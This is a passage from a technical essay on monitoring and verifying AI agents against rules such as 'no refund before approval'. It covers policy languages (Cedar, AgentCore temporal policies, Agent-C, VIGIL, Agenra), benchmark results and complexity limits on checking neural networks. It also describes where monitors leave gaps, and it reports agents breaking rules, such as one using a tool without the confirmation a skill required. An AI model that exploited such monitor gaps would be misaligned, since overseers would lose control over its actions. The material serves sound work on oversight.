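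Approval, the rule that no refund comes before a human approves one, passes this test. The monitor records whether an approval has occurred and halts the agent if it attempts a refund before then. Reply, the rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer, fails because the agent could always answer later, so halting it at any point could stop a run that would have complied.

A monitor that can only halt the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as Reply with a two-day deadline. Halting the agent when the two days are up doesn't produce an answer, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing. In 2012 David Basin and colleagues made this precise by distinguishing the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that can also act in the agent's place can enforce more rules. For example, it could send a standard apology one minute before each deadline,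 which would satisfy the formula but probably leave the customer dissatisfied.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor can also report on a rule without enforcing it. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed in 2006 that such a monitor should have three verdicts. It reports "satisfied" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. On the run with the broken kettle, the verdicts are:

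| Moment | True propositions | Approval | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | complaint | undecided | undecided |
| 1 | none | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | approval | satisfied | undecided |
| 3 | refund | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | answer | satisfied | undecided |

The verdict on Approval is final at moment 2, because the rule requires only one approval before the first refund. The verdict on Reply will never change, because no finite log can prove either compliance or a violation. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible, and Reply is a standard example of a non-monitorable property.

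Other liveness properties are monitorable. For "the agent sends a welcome email at some point", the monitor can report "satisfied" as soon as the email goes out. Every safety property is monitorable. If a violation is still possible after a finite run, some finite continuation makes it certain; otherwise, the verdict is already "satisfied".

The policy languages now used for AI agents mostly avoid the problem with Reply by treating each session as a finite run. Any complaint still unanswered when the session ends is a violation. The monitor can then reach a verdict, but only when it is too late for blocking a call to help.

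### Cedar and single requests

Cedar is a language for deciding who may do what in an application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, most of them at Amazon Web Services (AWS), designed it so that a program can also analyse the policies. Each policy permits or forbids requests, which consist of a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action affects). The shop could write:

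```
permit(principal == Agent::"support",
       action == Action::"refund",
       resource)
when { resource.approved };
```

This lets the support agent refund an order if the order's record has the attribute "approved". Cedar denies every request that no policy permits, and a matching "forbid" overrides all matching "permits".

Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy never changes data. These restrictions make analysis possible. With general loops, comparing two policies would be undecidable, as it is for the overseer's scripts. If policies could change data, a decision might depend on all earlier requests, so comparing two policies would mean searching through possible sequences of requests. Because Cedar allows neither, a program can translate any Cedar policy into a decidable logic and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which extends a SAT solver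 to handle numbers, text and sets.

The solver can check whether two sets of policies are equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same requests. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do-list application has one policy that lets every user create lists and see their own, and another that forbids interns to create lists. A developer merges the two into one policy that lets everyone except interns create lists and see their own. The solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. It finds one in which an intern called Aaron asks to see his own lists, which the old policies allowed but the new one denies. The developer can fix the mistake by barring interns only from creating lists. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that if the solver establishes that no request gets different results from the two versions, they are equivalent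 for all possible requests and data.

Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the policies of three example applications. Some can take longer, because checking equivalence is coNP-hard when conditions can combine yes-or-no attributes with "and", "or" and "not" in any way. Cutler and colleagues also timed decisions on individual requests in the same applications. Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and resources, and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, a popular general-purpose policy language.

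All this relies on Cedar's own code being correct. Its developers modelled the main components in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved properties such as "forbid overrides permit". Disselkoen and colleagues report that the proofs uncovered four bugs and that testing the production code uncovered another 21. Part of that testing compared the code with the Lean model on millions of random inputs.

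Cedar stores nothing between requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates agents' instructions into Cedar, calls the language "stateless by design" and leaves rules about sequences of actions to future work. The refund policy therefore works only if other software sets "approved" at the right time. Quota, the rule that refunds never outnumber approvals, can be enforced the same way if that software stores the number of unused approvals. Cedar's analysis doesn't cover that software, so the overseer has to trust it, as with the extra variables that simplified LTL formulas.

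### Rules about earlier calls

AWS made Cedar policies for AI agents generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each request to a tool and checks it against the policies. By August the service also offered temporal policies, which Amazon introduced in a text reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

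A temporal policy can depend on what the agent did earlier in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes it as an ordinary permit or forbid rule with an extra temporal block, in a language called Dogwood. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists three uses: requiring an approval before an action, limiting how often an action runs within a period, and keeping a running total below a threshold. Conditions can also compare an earlier event with the current request. In one of AWS's examples, the agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up earlier in the session.

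This language can express Approval without help from other software. The overseer can even require that the approval be for the same order, which the original formula does not. But each condition covers only events within a time window in the current session, so an agent that gets an approval on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday would need another approval. Limits on totals are an advantage over finite-state rules, because a reward machine needs a separate state for every amount it has to distinguish. It is less clear that the language can express Quota, which compares two running counts, because the uses that AWS lists compare one count or total with a fixed limit.

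A rule that only permits or forbids actions cannot enforce an instruction to reply, because it can block a request but cannot make the agent send an answer it never tries to send.

### Checking that a compliant ending is still possible

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose language can also state obligations about the future. It has five basic forms:

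| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Forall | every refund is below 500 euros |
| Exists | the agent calls the greeting tool at least once |
| Before | before reading an order, the agent has identified the customer who placed it |
| After | after opening a ticket, the agent replies to it |
| Seq | the agent opens a ticket and later closes it |

Rules can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". They can refer to call arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and facts in the tools' databases, such as who owns an order.

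Agent-C adds each call the agent proposes to the run so far and uses an SMT solver to check whether some continuation would satisfy the whole specification. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. This amounts to checking finite runs for the verdict "violated", and it can detect a conflict between rules before either is broken. Suppose one rule requires the agent to reply to every ticket it opens, and another forbids replies to a locked ticket. If the agent opens a ticket and tries to lock it before replying, the lock breaks neither rule by itself, but Agent-C blocks it because no continuation can satisfy both. A monitor that checked the rules separately would allow the lock and later block the reply.

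The solver shows only that the agent can still comply, not that it will. If the agent stops while a reply is outstanding, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error.

Rules that compare values can also replace some kinds of counting. Suppose every approval has its own number. "Every refund names an earlier approval" is a Before rule, and "no two refunds name the same approval" is the negation of a Seq rule. If both hold, refunds cannot outnumber approvals, so the overseer has enforced Quota, with no cap, in a language without counting. The two rules are slightly stricter than Quota because they also tie each refund to a specific approval.

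This expressive power makes it undecidable in general whether any run can comply with a rule. Agent-C's formulas can multiply whole numbers, so a rule can require a call whose arguments solve a given polynomial equation. A compliant run exists exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. When the solver cannot reach an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, so an overly complicated rule can block legitimate work but doesn't let violations through.

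Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the policies in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both complied in every case. Agent-C guarantees compliance with the rules as the researchers encoded them, so this result doesn't show that the encoding captures everything the English policies require.

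### VIGIL's rules over finite runs

VIGIL, the monitor by Li and colleagues, is for agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that other companies supply. Its language has six forms for common requirements:

| Form | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| absence | no sensitive record goes to an outsider |
| precedence | no refund on an order before an approval for that order |
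| response | every ticket the agent opens gets a later reply |
| bounded response | the reply comes within the next 20 events |
| resolution | a check follows the agent's last draft of a contract |
| until | after a fraud alert, no refunds until a supervisor clears it |

The overseer can use a variable to require that two events involve the same value, such as the same order number. The overseer can express other requirements by combining conditions with "not", "and", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point".

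Deciding whether a run complies is ordinary run checking, even though VIGIL uses an SMT solver for it. The record fixes every fact, so a program only needs to compare events. For a precedence rule on a run of 1,000 events, that means comparing at most about half a million pairs. The solver mainly helps by identifying which call broke the rule.

VIGIL makes the closed-world assumption that anything missing from the record did not happen. This is sensible for calls that pass through the monitor, but not for approval that a supervisor gives by telephone. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, so it can block an unapproved refund. It judges obligations that are still open, such as Reply, when the run ends. Because it checks each rule separately, it would allow the agent to lock a ticket that still needs a reply.

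Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs they had labelled compliant or violating. It detected 69 of the 72 violating runs, a recall of 95.8%, and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 compliant runs. Of its 77 alarms, 69 were correct, a precision of 89.6%. A language model that judged each whole run detected 48 of the violating runs, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier systems that check each call as the agent proposes it, detected 34 and 40.

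The precision depends on nearly half of the test runs being violations. If only one run in a hundred were a violation and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, then in 10,000 runs it would flag about 96 of the 100 violations and about 990 of the 9,900 compliant runs, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct. In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, 34 of its 44 alarms were correct. In one of these runs, the skill told the agent to stop unless it had confirmed that a company's command-line tool was recent enough, but the agent used the tool without confirming this. The rule it broke has the same form as Approval.

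Regular expressions are another way to write such policies. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the complete sequences of calls that the agent may make, and the monitor allows a call only if the run could still become one of those sequences. A "shuffle" operator allows two procedures to interleave, as when an agent handles two tickets at once. Checking a log against an ordinary regular expression takes polynomial time, but Alain Mayer and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1994 that the problem is NP-complete when the expression can contain shuffles. The difficulty comes from the length of the policy, so a short policy with a few shuffles should be easy to check. Sapien's policies can also pass a condition to a language model, but the guarantee for that condition is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

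### Permissions that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, designed a language in which each permission has a quota of uses. The quota is one unless the policy sets another number. For each call, the monitor goes through the permissions in order and deducts a use from the first one that matches and has uses left.

This makes policies surprisingly hard to revise. In their example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B and the second covers one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object:

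| The agent deletes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then B | allowed | B blocked |
| A, then A again | second deletion blocked | allowed |

After the change, if the agent deletes A first, that uses up the wider permission and leaves nothing for B. So an apparently more generous policy blocks a legitimate sequence of calls and also allows a forbidden one. Comparing the policies one request at a time, as Cedar's equivalence check does, would miss the blocked sequence, because the new permissions cover each individual request that the old ones did.

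A better rule for choosing which permission an action uses up does not always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent does A first. If the monitor counts A against the first permission, the agent can no longer do B, and if it counts A against the second, the agent can no longer do C. The monitor has to choose before the agent's later needs are known. Synthesis from LTL is hard partly because it also requires choices before later inputs are known.

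Agenra can certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. It searches for a pairing between the old counters and the new ones such that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new policy does too, and the counters remain paired after the call. If such a pairing exists, the guarantee covers runs of any length. A machine-checked program written in Lean verifies the pairing.

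The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test this, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. Agenra certified all 21 of the 51 revisions that preserved every allowed sequence and none of the 30 that did not. The researchers caution that this result does not show that the method always succeeds, and that the revisions do not represent the changes people make in practice. They also certified a real change, in which an open-source application raised its quota of free messages from five to ten.

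A revision can be unsafe even if it blocks nothing that was previously possible. In another example, the agent must send a report to Alice at most once, but raising the sending quota from one to two allows a second email. To find such violations, Agenra searches all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, using possible tool results that the overseer supplies. It labels a policy "vacuous" if it finds neither a violation nor any way for the agent to do its job. This guards against the loophole that an agent can satisfy Approval by doing nothing.

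Agenra can also express Quota directly. A reviewer can issue approvals that each cover one exact call, and the monitor uses up an approval before passing the call on. If every refund needs such an approval, refunds can never outnumber approvals, however many approvals are issued. This corresponds to a counter that can only block, one of the few kinds of unlimited memory that keep it tractable to check whether one rule implies another. A refund that fails in the payment system still uses up its approval, so the agent needs a new one to try again.

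### How many requirements fit

Approval and Quota are convenient examples, but they are weak evidence of how much of a typical instruction sheet a monitor could enforce. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined this for three benchmarks: airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They determined whether ordinary program code could enforce each security or safety requirement without a language model's judgement.

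| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench (car) | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Most of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as verifying that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five needed temporal logic or a way to track information from one call to another. On this evidence, Cedar and a well-maintained database could cover most of what is enforceable, and more expressive languages would add little. But Hong and colleagues' categories may understate the work involved, because a check that reads "approved" from a database counts as simple even though other software had to record the history.

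The other 33 requirements were mostly of four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| style | a medical assistant should remain neutral |
| no invented information | the agent gives only information that the user or the tools provided |
| procedure | the agent asks for a customer's details before the details of the trip |
| common sense | the agent offers no compensation unless the customer explicitly asks |

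Any temporal language can state that one step comes before another, so the third kind is probably difficult because its steps are hard to label, being questions in a conversation rather than tool calls. The fourth kind has the same problem, and Hong and colleagues suggest a substitute that a program can check: the compensation tools stay blocked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it also blocks the tools when a customer writes "I'd like some money back, please".

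The 74% is a share of the requirements in three policies, not of all the instructions a monitor might have to enforce. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, and only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify. Another 49 stated none, and 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Two of the three policies come from those seven benchmarks. A language model wrote most of the third, for medical records, because its benchmark had none. Without that policy, the share rises to 59 of 69, or about 86%. Hong and colleagues regard 74% as a lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more. That seems right for requirements already written precisely, but an overseer who starts from vague goals should expect a lower share.

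### What blocking does to the agent's work

An agent might follow every rule and still fail its tasks if its monitor keeps blocking its actions. Sah (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. After a blocked action, they recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the more complex shop tasks.

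This finding rests on a single study. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates the certainty of the evidence as "very low" and calls for independent replication. The figure also describes how the agents performed with the monitor in place, not how much the monitor reduced their performance. An agent that rarely finishes a task within the rules would score below 5% with or without the monitor.

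Other experiments have found that blocking helps. With Agent-C, the share of τ-bench tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Hong and colleagues found that task completion rose or held steady on all three of their benchmarks. It rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks, but the gains on the airline tasks were too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that blocking a call prevents the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the error message, which names the broken requirement, helps it find a permitted alternative.

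Model size could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Agent-C also helped Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model not much larger than Sah's. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of the shop tasks, up from 25.5%. What happens after a refusal may matter as much as model size. Agent-C makes the model generate a different call immediately, so the agent does not have to work out how to recover by itself.

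How success is measured also matters, because a monitor can seem to make agents worse if an overseer counts only fulfilled requests. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor from their company, Redpanda, that can block calls and remove protected data from a tool's response. With the monitor, agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1% without it. But the share of tasks that they completed usefully without exposing protected data or causing a forbidden effect rose by 21.8 percentage points.

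## What if the system being checked is a neural network?

A monitor checks an agent's calls one at a time, so the overseer learns of a forbidden call only when the agent attempts it. It would be better to verify in advance that the agent will never attempt one. A program can do this in a fraction of a second for a toy model with four states, but current agents run on neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and checking even a one-line specification against such a network can be extremely hard.

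### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Approval is one such property.

In the proof for Approval, we take any program A and build an agent that first runs A and then, if A halts, issues an unapproved refund. While A runs, the agent does nothing, which satisfies Approval. The agent therefore violates Approval exactly when A halts, so an algorithm that could check Approval for every agent could also solve the halting problem. An inactive agent violates Reply, so for that rule we build an agent that starts answering complaints once A halts. One of these two constructions works for each non-trivial property.

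Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to alignment in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume someone has already written a "judge", a program that returns true or false for any input and output of an AI model. Even then, no algorithm can decide for every model whether its outputs always satisfy the judge.

### One agent with limited memory and time

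Rice's theorem only excludes a checker that always finishes with the right answer for every program. It doesn't imply that any particular agent is uncheckable. If an agent's code contains no way to issue refunds, for example, a program can confirm Approval by reading it. A checker may also answer "unknown" when it cannot settle a case.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with a fixed amount of memory. An agent with *M* bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states, so an exhaustive search will eventually give the answer. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need to be checked by an even larger one. This overstates the memory needed, because by Savitch's theorem roughly *M*² bits are enough. The obstacle is time, which can still grow exponentially with *M*.

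A limit on running time has a similar effect. *Free Agency and Determinism* recounts the physicist Seth Lloyd's argument that a program can predict the decisions of any time-limited decision-maker, but that any general method must sometimes take longer than the time limit. The overseer can check one input by running the agent and waiting, but needs to know about all inputs, and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible messages of just 125 eight-bit characters.

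In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts that language models with a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision fall outside Rice's theorem. For these systems, the relevant results are about how much computation checking takes.

### ReLU networks

The best-studied case is the feedforward ReLU network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the shop uses a small network like this to score refund requests, and pays automatically when the score is above zero. The overseer wants no automatic refunds over 500 euros. A checker has to decide whether any input has an amount over 500 and a score above zero.

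This problem is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, as they are here. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) attributes the claim to Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, and the full proof to Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange in 2021. The evidence for a violation is a list of which neurons have positive sums. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a program can find a violating input in polynomial time. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ such lists.

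Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard by turning SAT formulas into networks. For the rule "*a* or not *b* or *c*", two neurons compute the smaller of 1 and *a* + (1 − *b*) + *c*, which is 1 exactly when the rule is true. Another neuron adds the results for all *n* rules and subtracts *n* − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every rule is true. Further neurons detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The specification only has to forbid an output of 1 when every input is 0 or 1, so all the difficulty comes from the network. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the network is free of violations is coNP-complete.

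These results assume exact fractions, but real hardware rounds numbers to a fixed number of bits, and ignoring the rounding can invalidate a guarantee. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for a network whose weights are already in a fixed format, both for linear conditions and for bit-vector conditions, which can refer to individual bits of a number.

The choice of language starts to matter if the number format is a separate part of the question, as when a shop imports a network with advice on how many bits to use. It takes only seven digits to specify a 1,000,000-bit format, but a single input in that format is exponentially longer. With linear conditions, short evidence is always enough, so the problem is still NP-complete. With bit-vector conditions, it becomes PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and at least PSPACE-hard for floating-point numbers. Alsmann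 and colleagues point out that the increase comes from the richer specification language, although an earlier paper had seemed to attribute it to rounding. Ordinary formats have at most 64 bits, so few overseers will notice the difference.

### Networks in a loop

An agent usually runs its network many times, using earlier outputs as part of later inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer repeatedly processes its own output. They ask whether it can ever reach a given region of outputs. The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

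- If the limit counts at full length, so that 1,000 steps add 1,000 to the size of the question, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in ordinary digits, so that nine digits can allow almost a billion steps, it is NEXPTIME-complete.
- Without a limit, it is undecidable.

The undecidability proof relies on storing an unlimited memory in the digits of a single number, which a real computer cannot do. If the computer stores each of the four outputs in 32 bits, the loop has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so the problem is decidable, but there may still be far too many states to search exhaustively.

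### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which read a sequence of symbols and combine information from different positions in it. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified kind, the unique-hard-attention transformer. In each attention layer, every position takes information from the one position that scores highest for it, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes information from many. After the last layer, the simplified transformer accepts or rejects the sequence.

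They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. Suppose the shop uses one to flag suspicious messages. Then no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, in general, whether the filter ever flags anything. Unlike the hardness result for ReLU networks, this doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

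The proof uses texts that list the steps of a long computation with 2ⁿ memory cells, each labelled with an *n*-bit number. Attention finds the most recent earlier cell with the same number, and the transformer checks that the new contents follow correctly from the old. A transformer whose size is polynomial in *n* can therefore check a counter with 2ⁿ digits. The shortest text it accepts can have more than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, so testing would not find it even for *n* = 10.

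The result depends on texts having no maximum length. If the context window is fixed and its length counts towards the size of the question, any accepted text is short enough to serve as evidence that one exists, so the problem is in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that restricting which positions a layer can attend to, and how it breaks ties, can lower the complexity to NEXPTIME. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot keep such large counters.

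| System | What a checker has to decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Can an input in one region give an output in another? | NP-complete |
| ReLU network in a fixed number format | the same | NP-complete |
| ReLU network with a separate fixed-point format | the same, with bit-vector conditions | PSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Does it accept any text, of any length? | EXPSPACE-complete |
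| Any program | Does it have a given non-trivial behavioural property? | undecidable |

### The case that alignment cannot be verified

Several authors conclude from such results that nobody will be able to verify the alignment of advanced AI. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that if an AI system can compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, checking whether it is safe is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. More capable systems can do more damage, so Yao expects society to demand error rates approaching zero just as checking becomes infeasible. Developers would then have to limit capability, accept a risk they cannot rule out, or find new methods.

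Yao also calls safety through machine learning a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, but Yao thinks the training examples needed for safety would require such a list. This claim seems too strong, since Approval covers an unlimited number of situations in one line. The argument is stronger for Honesty.

Agarwal argues that no method can be sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (certify every aligned one) and fast at the same time. Part of the argument is that tests can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. If no test input falls between 0.04 and 0.06, an aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give identical answers on every test. This part of the argument assumes that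 a fast checker can learn about a system only by trying inputs, but an overseer with access to the code could read θ directly.

Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. A fast method that passes ranges of values through a network could certify a property on 49% of the target region, but was inconclusive on larger parts. The network had only two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. These neurons divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A program can therefore check the property exactly over the whole target region by solving at most 529 small linear problems.

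*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies on a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order statement is true in every finite structure. The paper infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, but grants that exhaustive search can determine safety for any one configuration. An overseer with one agent on known hardware only needs to check that configuration.

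Gumbau Mezquita also considers agents that modify themselves. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next version is still safe, at least for some methods of self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But an overseer can require each new version to pass a separate check before it takes over. If the new version is a fixed finite system, the check is decidable, although it may take far too long.

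Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable. He still considers worst-case results appropriate because a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases, and rare failures add up. For example, an agent that has a hundred million conversations a day and fails in one out of ten million will fail about ten times a day.

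### Are typical networks easier?

In complexity theory, "worst case" refers to the network that takes longest to check, while in Großmann's argument about rare failures it refers to the input on which a given network behaves worst. If a complete checker finishes quickly on the shop's network, it has still covered every input in the specified region, including the rare ones. Its guarantee is just as strong even though it would take centuries to check some other network.

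The reply that typical cases are easier is therefore sound in principle, and it has held for small networks. Agarwal describes complete solvers as practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, but Bergsträßer and colleagues say that transformers remain largely out of reach for such tools. A network with billions of weights may still be hard to check even if it was trained on ordinary data rather than built from a SAT problem. An overseer can find out only by running the checker, and still has no guarantee if it hasn't finished after a month.

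### Building systems that can be checked

Melo and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from Rice's theorem. Because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, they propose building AI systems from components and operations that provably preserve the desired property. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they note that even a model that always halts can become part of an agent that doesn't, if someone puts it in a loop. A step counter that forces the agent to stop would restore the guarantee.

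Halting makes the question decidable, but as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't make checking feasible or the system aligned. Even a ReLU network without loops, which always halts, is NP-complete to check. A cap on steps is still useful because it avoids the undecidable case and, if low enough, the NEXPTIME-complete one.

In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), Bournez and colleagues prove that checking a single pass is NP-complete even with at most four neurons per layer, so limiting the number of neurons per layer is not enough alone to make checking tractable. The depth or the weights must also be restricted. Building for verification seems realistic for a small component such as the refund scorer, but nobody has shown how to build a general customer-service agent this way.

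### Checking what reaches the outside world

The overseer can also check the interface through which the network acts, without examining the network itself. Melo and colleagues describe a simple version, in which a judge examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. The policy languages for tool calls apply the same idea to agents.

To verify such an arrangement, the overseer can model the network as an opponent that may attempt any call at any time. Suppose the gateway between the agent and its tools has ten yes-or-no variables, and the agent can attempt 20 kinds of call. The model has at most 1,024 states and 20,480 transitions, however many weights the network has. If the gateway blocks every refund until an approval arrives, a program can quickly prove that the whole system satisfies Approval. The proof still holds if the network changes, as long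 as the agent can't alter or bypass the gateway. For rules of this kind, this answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification.

If the labelling function that recognises leaks is a neural network, the overseer has to trust or verify that network. Großmann cites a proof that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Filters that judge the meaning of text are therefore less reliable than a gateway that checks whether a database entry is marked "approved".

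The gateway's data may also be wrong. *CAGE* (2026) shows that checking two sources of error separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the refund limit is 100 euros for regular customers and 80 for others, and the agent tries to refund 78 euros to a customer recorded as regular. If only the amount is uncertain, by up to 5 euros, the refund is at most 83, which is under the limit of 100. If only the customer's status is uncertain, the refund is still 78, which is under the lower limit of 80. But if both are uncertain, the shop may pay 83 euros to a customer whose limit is 80.

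And like any monitor, a gateway can block bad refunds but cannot make the network give a useful answer.

### What the choice of language controls

The time bound for LTL model checking is the size of the model times a factor that depends on the formula. The choice of language affects the formula's factor, but if the model contains a neural network, even a specification as simple as "the score never exceeds zero" leaves the model's size unchanged. For any language that can state this rule, the checking problem is at least as hard as checking the rule.

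A richer language can make checking harder. For instance, to compare a network's behavior in a test with its behavior in real work, the checker needs two copies of the network, so 300 neurons become 600 and the number of possible activation lists rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

The language also determines which parts of the system the checker has to examine. If a rule covers only calls that pass through the gateway, the checker can ignore the network. Approval and Quota can be written this way. Privacy can too if simple code can recognise a leak, as can Shutdown if the overseer's switch cuts the agent off without its cooperation. Trade-off, Same conduct and Honesty depend on how the network chooses among permitted actions, so the overseer needs evidence about the network itself to check them.

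## Can the overseer check a proof instead of searching for the answer?

The computation estimates so far assume that the overseer's program must determine on its own whether the agent complies. But confirming an answer can take far less computation than finding one, as with the group of 300 mutual friends on Facebook. An overseer could therefore require the AI, or the company that built it, to supply evidence of compliance, called a certificate, and check only that. The overseer doesn't have to trust whoever produced the certificate, because a faulty one fails the check.

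### Evidence of a violation

The certificate for a violation is a run that breaks the rule, like the counterexamples that LTL model checkers report. The overseer's program replays the steps and confirms that the model allows each one.

These certificates are short if the model is a list of individual states, but they can be very long if the model is described by variables. For example, if an agent counts through every combination of 40 yes-or-no variables before issuing an unapproved refund, the shortest violating run has about a trillion steps. An agent also has little reason to report its own violations, so the overseer may need a second AI to look for them.

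### An invariant for Approval

No single run can prove compliance, since compliance concerns all of them. An inductive invariant covers every run by looking at one step at a time. It is a condition on states that passes three tests:

1. The starting state satisfies it.
2. If a state satisfies it, so does every state one step later.
3. No state that satisfies it breaks the rule.

Suppose the shop's gateway has three variables, *approved*, *queued* and *refunded*, which all start as false. It allows these actions:

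| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| approve | always | *approved* becomes true |
| queue | *approved* is true | *queued* becomes true |
| pay | *queued* is true | *refunded* becomes true and *queued* false |
| email | always | none |

The obvious candidate is the rule itself, refunded → approved. It fails the second test. A state in which only *queued* is true satisfies it, but paying from there breaks it. The gateway never reaches that state, but the test covers every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. The solution is to strengthen the condition:

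(queued → approved) ∧ (refunded → approved).

The condition holds at the start, when *queued* and *refunded* are false. "Approve" makes *approved* true, which satisfies both parts. "Queue" is possible only after an approval. "Pay" is possible only when *queued* is true, so by the first part *approved* is also true. "Email" changes nothing. The condition therefore always holds, and no refund comes before an approval.

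Searching this gateway's eight states would have been just as easy. But if the shop has 1,000 orders with three variables each, the number of states has 904 digits, while the checker still examines only four actions per order.

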